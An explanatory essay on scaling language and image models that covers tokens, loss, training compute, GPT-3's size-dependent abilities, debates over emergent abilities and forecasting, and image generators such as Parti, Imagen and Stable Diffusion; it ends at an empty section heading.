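# Scaling text and image models to billions of parameters, and the gap to human learning efficiency

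## What do parameters, training data and data efficiency mean?

Text generators, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and image generators, which draw a picture from a caption, are neural networks. These are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. From about 2019 these systems improved very quickly. Much of the work was scaling, which means making the models bigger and training them on more data, with little change to their basic design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's text model GPT-3. The paper describes its training method as the one used for GPT-2, the previous model, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

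People who discuss scaling often claim both that it produced generators far more capable than almost anyone expected, and that matching people's general intelligence and their ability to learn from little data would take far more computation still. These claims need separate evidence. The first concerns the past, and researchers can check it against families of models that differ mainly in size. Brown and colleagues, for instance, trained eight models on the same amount of text, the largest 1,400 times the size of the smallest. The second is a forecast. It requires an estimate of how much data people learn from, a rule for extending present trends far beyond the measured range, and some reason to think that training methods will not improve much in the meantime. However well scaling has worked, a better method could still close the gap to people without much more computation. The forecast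 also combines two goals, since a machine could equal people at every task and still need thousands of lifetimes of reading to learn them.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of "highest", which a tokenizer may split into "high" and "est". A token of English is roughly three quarters of a word on average. The web pages used for the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens.

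Given a stretch of text, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in those experiments. Its parameters are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, and a second step that processes each list on its own. The parameters are mostly the multipliers in these steps. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where width is the length of each list. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion. The table that converts tokens into lists adds about 0.6 billion, and people usually quote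 the total as 175 billion.

All of these numbers start out random. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model reads a passage and, at each position, gives its probabilities for the next token.
2. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and computes an error.
3. Working backwards through the network, the program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error.
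4. It nudges every parameter in the direction that makes the error smaller.

Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token at each position. During training, the input for the next position always includes the true token, even if the model predicted a different one. When someone uses the finished model, there is no true token, so the program picks one using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

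Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, when the model learns to predict a very large body of text. One full pass through a body of data is an epoch. Developers sometimes make more passes through some sources than others. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but on less than half of the filtered web pages they had collected.

### Loss and log-perplexity

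The error in that cycle has an exact definition. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model has read "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

−ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39

If the model had given the word a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69. A probability of 0.01 would have given a loss of 4.61, and a probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero. The model's loss on a text is the average loss over all the tokens in it. This is called cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.39 means a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would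 have a loss of 10.8.

Loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a modest change in loss can reflect a large change in prediction. On a standard test text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model tested in the same way. The loss fell from about 3.6 to 3.0.

Loss also measures compression, because better predictions allow a smaller file. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent, a result that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A good code gives short labels to likely tokens and long labels to unlikely ones. A token with probability 0.25 needs two bits, and one with probability 0.01 needs between six and seven.

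Raschka points out that a loss figure measures prediction, not success at tasks, though it has tracked perceived usefulness surprisingly well. It also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. This includes reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which a model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it according to its scores. Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare because different tokenizers and datasets give different scores, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. When a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model has more to guess in each piece. Researchers can correct for tokenizer differences by reporting loss in bits per byte of text, but they still have to agree on which text to test.

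### How an image model learns

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. In each training step, the program blends a training image with random noise. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) writes the blend as √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise, where α runs from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). In that paper, the network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the added noise. The loss is the average squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. According to *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), this simple measure works better in practice than the more elaborate one derived from theory. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats until an image remains. Parameters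 and compute mean the same for these models as for text models, but the loss is a different quantity, so an image model's loss can't be compared with a text model's.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic that a training run performs. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. For a language model there is a handy estimate:

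training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward calculation through the network uses two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward calculation takes about twice as much work, so it adds four.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

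A machine that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need about ten years to finish.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the arithmetic in the attention step. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, which is 1.12 times the rule's figure. An error of that size hardly matters when the quantities being compared differ by factors of ten or a thousand. Reinforcement learning needs a different calculation because the model must first generate the attempts it learns from.

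"Size" can mean parameters or compute, and a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026) uses the rule to estimate training compute for a range of recent models with downloadable weights. One of them, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's number. But its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3, and so used about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's total. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those active parameters count in the calculation. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time.

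### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. Many papers call it sample efficiency. Researchers compare two models by fixing a target, such as a certain loss or test accuracy, and counting the training examples or tokens each model needed to reach it. Compute efficiency is how few operations a model needs to reach the same target.

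A model can be more data-efficient than another and still take more compute to train. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens than smaller ones. But a larger model uses more compute on each token. Suppose a model with ten times the parameters reaches the same loss on a fifth of the tokens. It is five times as data-efficient, but by the rule above its training takes 10 × ⅕ = 2 times the compute.

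Experiments can separate data efficiency from compute efficiency by holding either data or compute equal. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) did this to compare models that read text as tokens with models that read it as raw bytes, which for English means roughly letter by letter. The conventional view is that token-based models learn more from the same compute, because a byte-level model takes many more steps to get through a page, while byte-level models learn more from the same text. In longer training runs, the byte-level models no longer consistently outperformed token-based models trained on the same data. A ranking by data efficiency may therefore hold only for a particular amount of training.

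The compute rule counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so ten passes through a billion tokens take as much compute as one pass through ten billion. But the repeated case uses only a tenth as much distinct text, and the amount of distinct text is often the more informative number for comparisons with people. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of ways to adapt trained models, argues that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if researchers report data and compute together.

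### Learning from scratch and learning one more task

The amount of data a model needs depends heavily on where it starts. A language model's initial random parameters contain no information about words, grammar or facts, and pretraining a modern model can take trillions of tokens. After pretraining, the model may need very little data to learn a new task. Developers can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Van Duijn and colleagues say that a few thousand examples are typically enough to make a pretrained model an expert at a task such as spotting spam.

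In-context learning needs even fewer examples. The user puts an instruction or some examples into the input, and the model follows them without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, and sometimes one or none. They saw this as a step towards human efficiency when the model is used, but said its efficiency during pretraining was poor because it had read far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

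They were unsure how much of this was learning. A model that translates after seeing a few examples must have learned to translate during pretraining, and the examples mostly help it identify which skill to apply. Unscrambling the letters of a word, or using an invented word after reading its definition, seems more like learning a new skill. Most tasks probably fall somewhere in between.

The same difficulty arises with people. An adult who learns a card game from a two-minute explanation already has decades of experience with language and other games, so those two minutes are better compared to fine-tuning or in-context learning than to pretraining. The closest human counterpart to pretraining is childhood. Even a child doesn't quite learn from scratch, because evolution has shaped the child's brain, whereas a network starts with random parameter values.

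## Why did larger text models surprise people?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The data was 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and upvoted. OpenAI trained the model only to predict the next token.

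*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared four sizes of the model on tests it had not been trained for. In one test, LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read the whole passage. The smallest model, with 117 million parameters, got 46% right. The next two got 55% and 60%, and the largest, GPT-2, got 63%, above the previous record of 59%. But GPT-2 answered only 4% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random.

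GPT-2's ability to translate surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed web pages that were not in English. Only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through, some 500 times less than earlier translation systems had used. GPT-2 still translated French into English better than several systems built for the purpose, though much worse than the best one. It probably learned from English web pages that quote a French sentence and then give its meaning after a phrase such as "which translates as". A model that can translate will predict the words after that phrase more accurately. Ordinary text contains similar examples of many other tasks, so a model can learn them without anyone labelling the data.

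OpenAI expected these scores to rise further with more compute and data. Other researchers were doubtful. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk et al., 2020) pointed out that a recent doubling of model size had added only 1.5 points to the best LAMBADA score, and argued that using vastly more hardware and data was not the way forward.

### The eight sizes of GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, described eight models of different sizes that shared one basic design and the same amount of training text. Differences in their performance therefore come almost entirely from size and the extra compute that larger models require. Differences between GPT-2 and GPT-3 are harder to attribute to size, because OpenAI also collected far more text for GPT-3 and filtered it differently.

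Brown and colleagues tested the models mainly by few-shot prompting, in-context learning from several solved examples. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86% with several. The previous record was 68%. The table gives few-shot scores for all eight model sizes on four other tests, and shows how well people could spot articles the models had written.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | SAT analogies | Two-digit addition | Removing stray symbols from a word | People's accuracy at spotting its articles |
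|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50% | 31% | 2% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 350 million | 56% | 40% | 4% | 0.3% | 61% |
| 760 million | 57% | 43% | 4% | 2% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 60% | 41% | 5% | 4% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 64% | 48% | 9% | 7% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 64% | 52% | 12% | 11% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 67% | 54% | 56% | 27% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 73% | 65% | 100% | 67% | 52% |

Scores on SuperGLUE, which averages eight language tasks, rise fairly steadily with model size. So do scores on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, on which applicants averaged 57%. But someone who had seen only the six smallest models do addition would have had little reason to expect the largest to get every two-digit sum right.

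The researchers tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each kind and counted only exact answers as correct. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. It scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition, about 25% with four digits and 9 or 10% with five. On two-digit multiplication it scored 29%. Memorization can't explain much of this, because when the researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems, they found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating answers rather than recalling them.

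The news experiment measured how convincing the models' writing was. The researchers took 25 headlines and subheadings from a news website and had each model write articles of about 200 words for them. For each model, around 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and rated how likely each was to have been written by a human or a machine. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers had another group read articles from a deliberately bad model, and that group was right 86% of the time. Readers of GPT-3's articles were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A smaller follow-up with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%.

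GPT-3 also had odd gaps. It performed no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and no model of any size could reliably reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 scored 72% on the official SuperGLUE test, well below the 89% of the best model trained for those tasks. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data. Brown and colleagues rescored GPT-3 on the questions that were definitely clean and found that most results hardly changed, so the leak does not account for the main findings.

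### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The fall in loss did not surprise OpenAI, whose researchers had already fitted a formula relating loss to training compute. GPT-3 stayed close to the predicted curve over a further hundredfold increase in compute. But the formula did not predict what a model with that loss could do.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) focused on this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, comparing it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day. The loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny fraction of that text, so a model can go from failing at them to getting most of them right with almost no effect on the average. They point out that on three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%, the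 13-billion model scored 8% and the largest scored 80%.

Models from other companies showed similar jumps. DeepMind's Gopher was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects, with four options per question. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Google models that wrote short computer programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size. The next doubling, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, raised the share of correct programs from 6% to 13%.

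Language models also surprised people because users can type anything into them, so an ability can remain unnoticed until somebody asks for it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players discovered that with the right input they could get the game to discuss any subject.

Reactions at the time fit this account. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that the ability to pick up tasks from examples came just from a larger model and more data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called this ability "surprising behavior" and noted that it was mostly absent in GPT-2.

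### A forecasting contest

People misremember what they expected, so forecasts made in advance are better evidence of surprise than anecdotes. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks (standard tests) by the middle of each of the next four years. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool.

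The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH. MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems that require a written answer. The best model at the start of 2021 solved about 7% of them. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that scores rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 |
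|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed bold to Steinhardt. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes progress on the benchmark as much faster than predicted. A later review, *AI forecasting two years in*, says the true scores fell in the far right tail of the forecasts, meaning forecasters had thought such high scores very unlikely. Experts Steinhardt had talked to also guessed too low.

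Underestimating the effect of size was only part of the reason predictions for MATH were too low. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) describes Minerva, the Google system that scored 50.3%. The researchers started with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that solved only about 9% of the problems, and trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. They then had it write out its working and took the most common answer from many attempts. With a single attempt, it solved about 34%. The MATH paper's claim that better methods were needed was partly right, but those methods were simple and arrived within 18 months.

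However, progress was slower than the forecasters had predicted on the contest's test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

Forecasters have since become better calibrated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which forecasters predicted AI scores for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

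### The scaling hypothesis and its doubters

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, drew a much larger conclusion from GPT-3 than its makers did. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Branwen first published in 2020, argues that intelligence comes from simple neural units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. On this view, abilities such as reasoning or learning from examples appear without researchers designing them when a large enough network has to predict rich enough data.

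To explain how this could happen, Branwen starts from the observation that networks learn shortcuts first. A small network can lower its loss by memorizing common sums or learning which words tend to occur together. But web text contains far too many different sums to memorize. With enough data and parameters, a general procedure for addition eventually becomes a more efficient way to predict the answers than an ever-longer list of them, so training favours the procedure. The same reasoning applies to learning from examples. A model whose training text contains thousands of slightly different tasks does better with a general skill at recognizing and continuing them. This was a conjecture, and nobody had checked it by looking inside the network. GPT-3's carrying mistakes are only indirect evidence for it.

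Even Branwen had not expected GPT-3 to do so well. With earlier models, the gains from scaling had seemed to be starting to shrink, and it looked as though further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. But the gains continued, and Branwen forecast that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful.

Many researchers dismissed GPT-3 as an expensive way to get moderate gains on benchmarks. By 2022, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several companies had built their own versions and people had begun to call the result obvious. The essay also makes predictions, which Branwen later annotated with their outcomes. It suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, and progress in mathematics has since confirmed this. Branwen also expected large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public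 use their models directly, but ChatGPT's success pushed them all into doing so. Branwen calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction. The prediction that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by misleading images remains unproven.

Models have kept improving as developers used more compute, which supports the central claim in one respect. It is harder to judge whether scale is sufficient, because later results don't isolate the effect of size. Developers also changed their data and training methods, as Minerva illustrates.

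In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) accepted that loss would keep falling and that a model with a low enough loss would have a large share of human abilities. But nost disagreed with scaling enthusiasts about how quickly those abilities would arrive. If the important ones appear only as loss nears its lowest achievable value, a tenfold increase in compute might make no noticeable difference. The enthusiasts' case therefore depended on showing that GPT-3 was already meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and nost did not think they had shown it.

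One reason for the surprise was a comparison in the GPT-3 paper. On many tasks, GPT-3 with few-shot prompts did about as well as BERT-Large, a model roughly 500 times smaller that had been fine-tuned for each task. Either the prompts failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra parameters had added very little. Few-shot scores also mix ability at a task with skill at working out which task the user wants, an ambiguity OpenAI acknowledged. The researcher janus found that when GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, it often had not attempted a translation. A larger model that is better at guessing the task will therefore seem to have improved more at doing it than it has.

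Nost also thought that the news experiment made GPT-3 look more consistent than it was. In nost's view, most samples from a language model seem fine, but then one contains a blunder no human would make, such as a plot summary in which a character dies and is later alive in hospital. Larger models, nost thought, only go longer before this happens. The experiment gives this only limited support. People recognized even the most easily identified of GPT-3's short articles only 61% of the time, so none contained a mistake that gave it away to nearly everyone. But people were almost as poor at spotting the 350-million-parameter model's articles as those of a model nearly twenty times larger, which fits nost's view that small models already had much of the fluency.

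Some of nost's doubts held up better than others. Nost was right that simple prompts understate what a model can do, and added a few months after writing the draft that better ways of eliciting answers had already made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. But nost wrongly predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Less than a year later, Minerva solved half of the MATH problems. By the end of 2025 the best systems were solving two-fifths of FrontierMath, and they have improved much further since. A defender could reply that these systems owe a lot to new training methods, and that nost was writing about size. That would support the narrow claim about size, but not the expectation that future language models would be useful and "banal".

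### Were the jumps an effect of scoring?

Nost noticed that GPT models almost never switch suddenly from failure to success, with arithmetic as the one known exception. Others soon reported many more. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They listed dozens of cases, including arithmetic and MMLU. If such jumps are real changes in the models, a developer might train a slightly larger model and get a dangerous ability without warning.

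In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

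| Accuracy on each token | Average number of tokens right, out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 19.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

When accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 95%, the all-or-nothing score rises more than fivefold. Below 70%, the model seems to have no ability, even though it gets most of the tokens right. The effect is stronger for longer answers. In a comment on nost's post two years earlier, janus calculated that a model with 90% accuracy per token would almost never complete a 100-token task without a mistake, while one with 99% accuracy would do so more than a third of the time.

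Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability came from the way answers were scored. When they gave GPT-3-family models partial credit on arithmetic, based on how close each answer was to the right one, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, so steady improvement earns no credit until that option ranks first. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image networks by choosing a similarly strict score.

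An experiment in nost's post also suggests that looking only at a small model's first guess can miss what it has learned. OpenAI researchers had reported that very small models answer "George Washington" when asked for any American president, and that only models with billions of parameters learn the order. Nost gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents and checked how highly they ranked the correct next name. The smaller models often had it among their top ten guesses.

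Strict scoring doesn't fully explain every jump. The sum of two two-digit numbers has at most three digits, so there is little room for errors to multiply. The GPT-3 models' scores on these sums rose from 9% at 2.7 billion parameters to 12% at 6.7 billion and 56% at 13 billion. If the models wrote every answer as three digits, one at a time, those scores would imply an accuracy per digit of about 45%, 49% and 82%. That rise is gentler, but it still has an abrupt step at the last doubling. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores.

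The strict score is often the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. For a user, the ability to get the whole answer right really can arrive quickly. Researchers can use Schaeffer and colleagues' result to anticipate this, but only if they measure partial success on the right task while the models are still failing at it. It doesn't help with abilities they discover only after release.

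## Did image models improve with size in the same way?

Image models also improve with size, and their loss falls along smooth curves much like those of text models. But size explains less of their progress than it does for text models. New methods have let small image models outperform models thirty times larger, and much of what an image generator can do depends on the language model that encodes its prompt.

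### Two ways to generate an image

OpenAI's DALL·E generates images as a language model generates text, by predicting one token at a time. A 256 × 256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, too many for a transformer to predict one by one. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore trained a separate network to compress each image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 8,192. They then trained DALL·E, a transformer with 12 billion parameters, to predict the next token in sequences made of a caption followed by the 1,024 tokens of its image. Given a new caption, DALL·E generates 1,024 image tokens, which the compression network turns back into a picture.

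OpenAI trained DALL·E on 250 million captioned images from the internet. In a comparison with an earlier system, a majority of five judges found DALL·E's picture more realistic 90% of the time. The judges saw only the best of DALL·E's 512 attempts at each caption, as ranked by another network.

Generating an image one token at a time is slow. A single image can take 30 seconds, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history. Diffusion models instead remove noise from the whole picture at once. Two well-known examples, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, appeared in 2022. Imagen makes a picture only 64 pixels wide, which two more diffusion networks enlarge to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, then expands the result.

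Both designs can produce good pictures. In 2022 Google also built Parti, which predicts tokens as DALL·E does. Parti scored 7.23 on FID, the usual measure of image quality, and Imagen scored 7.27. Researchers calculate FID by passing thousands of generated pictures and real photographs through an image-recognition network and measuring how much the two collections differ statistically, so a lower score is better. A random sample of real photographs scored 2.47. FID does not measure whether each picture matches its caption.

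### Parti at four sizes

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Parti, a model trained at four sizes on the same mixture of captioned images. This makes Parti the closest equivalent to the GPT-3 family among image models.

| Parameters | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
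| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The researchers also gave all four models the same prompts. Overall quality improved most between 750 million and 3 billion parameters. On a prompt for an astronaut riding a horse through a forest, beside a river with water lilies, the 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest one.

Those two models differed on prompts that required specific knowledge. For a prompt describing a blue Porsche 356 in front of a yellow brick wall, the 3-billion model drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a blend of several 1960s sports cars. Only the 20-billion model drew the right car. It was also better at rendering text in pictures, and correctly wrote "Welcome Friends!" on a kangaroo's sign and "Very Deep Learning" on a road sign. It drew the correct number of animals for "Four cats surrounding a dog", and could show a violin from the back.

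People compared pictures from the 20-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models on 1,600 varied prompts. They thought the larger model's picture matched the prompt better in 63% of comparisons and looked more realistic in 57%. Its advantage was especially clear for writing, unusual viewpoints and imaginary scenes. There was no difference for fruit, vegetables and plants.

Parti's FID hardly changed between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, yet the writing in its images became legible. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern, with its average score rising steadily and some abilities appearing late. Strict scoring may explain part of Parti's improvement too, since one wrong letter spoils a word. The comparison between Parti's sizes is not perfectly clean, because Google gave the text-reading part of the largest model extra language training. This made little difference in a trial on the 3-billion-parameter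 model.

Even the largest Parti had many weaknesses:

- **Counting.** It could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind. Eight attempts at "ten red apples" contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. With two kinds of object, such as two baseballs and three tennis balls, it almost always failed.
- **Position.** It often got above and below right, but left and right were usually random.
- **Absence.** Given a prompt for a plate with no bananas, it tended to draw bananas.
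- **Writing.** A few letters were often wrong even in simple signs, and more so in complicated scenes.

The larger model was worse in one respect. When prompted for pictures in the style of van Gogh, the 3-billion-parameter model produced varied results, while the 20-billion-parameter model mostly produced pictures that looked like *The Starry Night*.

Size also can't explain the difference between Parti and DALL·E. The smallest Parti has about 1/34 as many parameters as DALL·E, but its FID of 14.10 is better than both figures Google's researchers gave for DALL·E, 17.89 in the Imagen paper and about 28 in the Parti paper. Parti had far more training images and a better compression network. It also used classifier-free guidance, in which the program compares the predictions the model makes with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference, so the picture follows the caption more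 closely.

### The network that reads the prompt

Imagen, an image generator, uses a text encoder to turn a caption into lists of numbers and three diffusion networks to produce an image from those numbers. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) chose as the encoder T5-XXL, an existing language model with 4.6 billion parameters that had been trained only on text. They kept its parameters fixed while training the diffusion networks, which have 2 billion, 600 million and 400 million parameters.

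They then varied the size of each part. Enlarging the main drawing network improved the pictures, but enlarging the text encoder improved both their realism and their match to the caption much more. More than half of the full system's parameters are therefore in the text encoder, which was trained without images.

One likely reason is that the drawing network can't recover information the encoder loses. "A horse riding an astronaut" contains the same words as the more usual "an astronaut riding a horse". If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for both, even a perfect drawing network will put the astronaut on the horse. An encoder can learn such distinctions from ordinary text, which is far more plentiful than captioned images, but the model still has to learn what a horse looks like from pictures.

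Saharia and colleagues also tried the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With simple captions, it matched T5-XXL on automatic measures. On a harder set, which included prompts such as "a panda making latte art", people preferred the images made with T5-XXL in all 11 categories. CLIP's encoder is also much smaller, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

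*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image models on 801 very hard prompts written with AI help, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. A picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 passed 14.9% of the time, and 33.0% when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. Rewriting helped most when the difficulty could be solved in words. On prompts that require a calculation, the pass rate rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, presumably because the language model could work out a suitable number for each die in advance. On prompts about space and perspective, it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

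### Why small models can draw well

Stable Diffusion's first version has 860 million parameters in its drawing network and 123 million in its text encoder, and it runs on an ordinary graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3 is about 180 times as large. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) and gave two main reasons why a diffusion model can be so small.

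Most of the information in a digital image is detail that people can't see. A model trained directly on pixels uses much of its capacity and compute on that detail. Rombach and colleagues first trained a compression network to discard it, then trained the diffusion model on the compressed images, so that more of the diffusion model's capacity and compute went to what the picture shows. They could train the compression network once and reuse it for many generators.

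Diffusion models also reuse their parameters, because the same network runs at every step of noise removal. The systems that Rombach and colleagues discuss run it between 25 and 1,000 times per image. A small diffusion model can therefore do a lot of computation on each image.

Pictures probably also leave more room for error than text. Thousands of different pictures would satisfy a request for a dog on a beach, even with a wave slightly the wrong shape. A text model answers questions about law, chemistry and programming, where a single wrong word can matter. Parti needed its largest size for pictures that also depended on exact facts or spelling, such as the Porsche and the road sign.

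Later versions of Stable Diffusion were larger. *SDXL* (2023) describes one with a drawing network of 2.6 billion parameters, three times the earlier size. Users clearly preferred its pictures, but its developers had also changed the network's design. To separate the effects of size and design, *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compared drawing networks trained on the same data with the same text encoder. SDXL's network outperformed others with a similar number of parameters, so part of its advantage came from design.

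### Scaling laws for images and video

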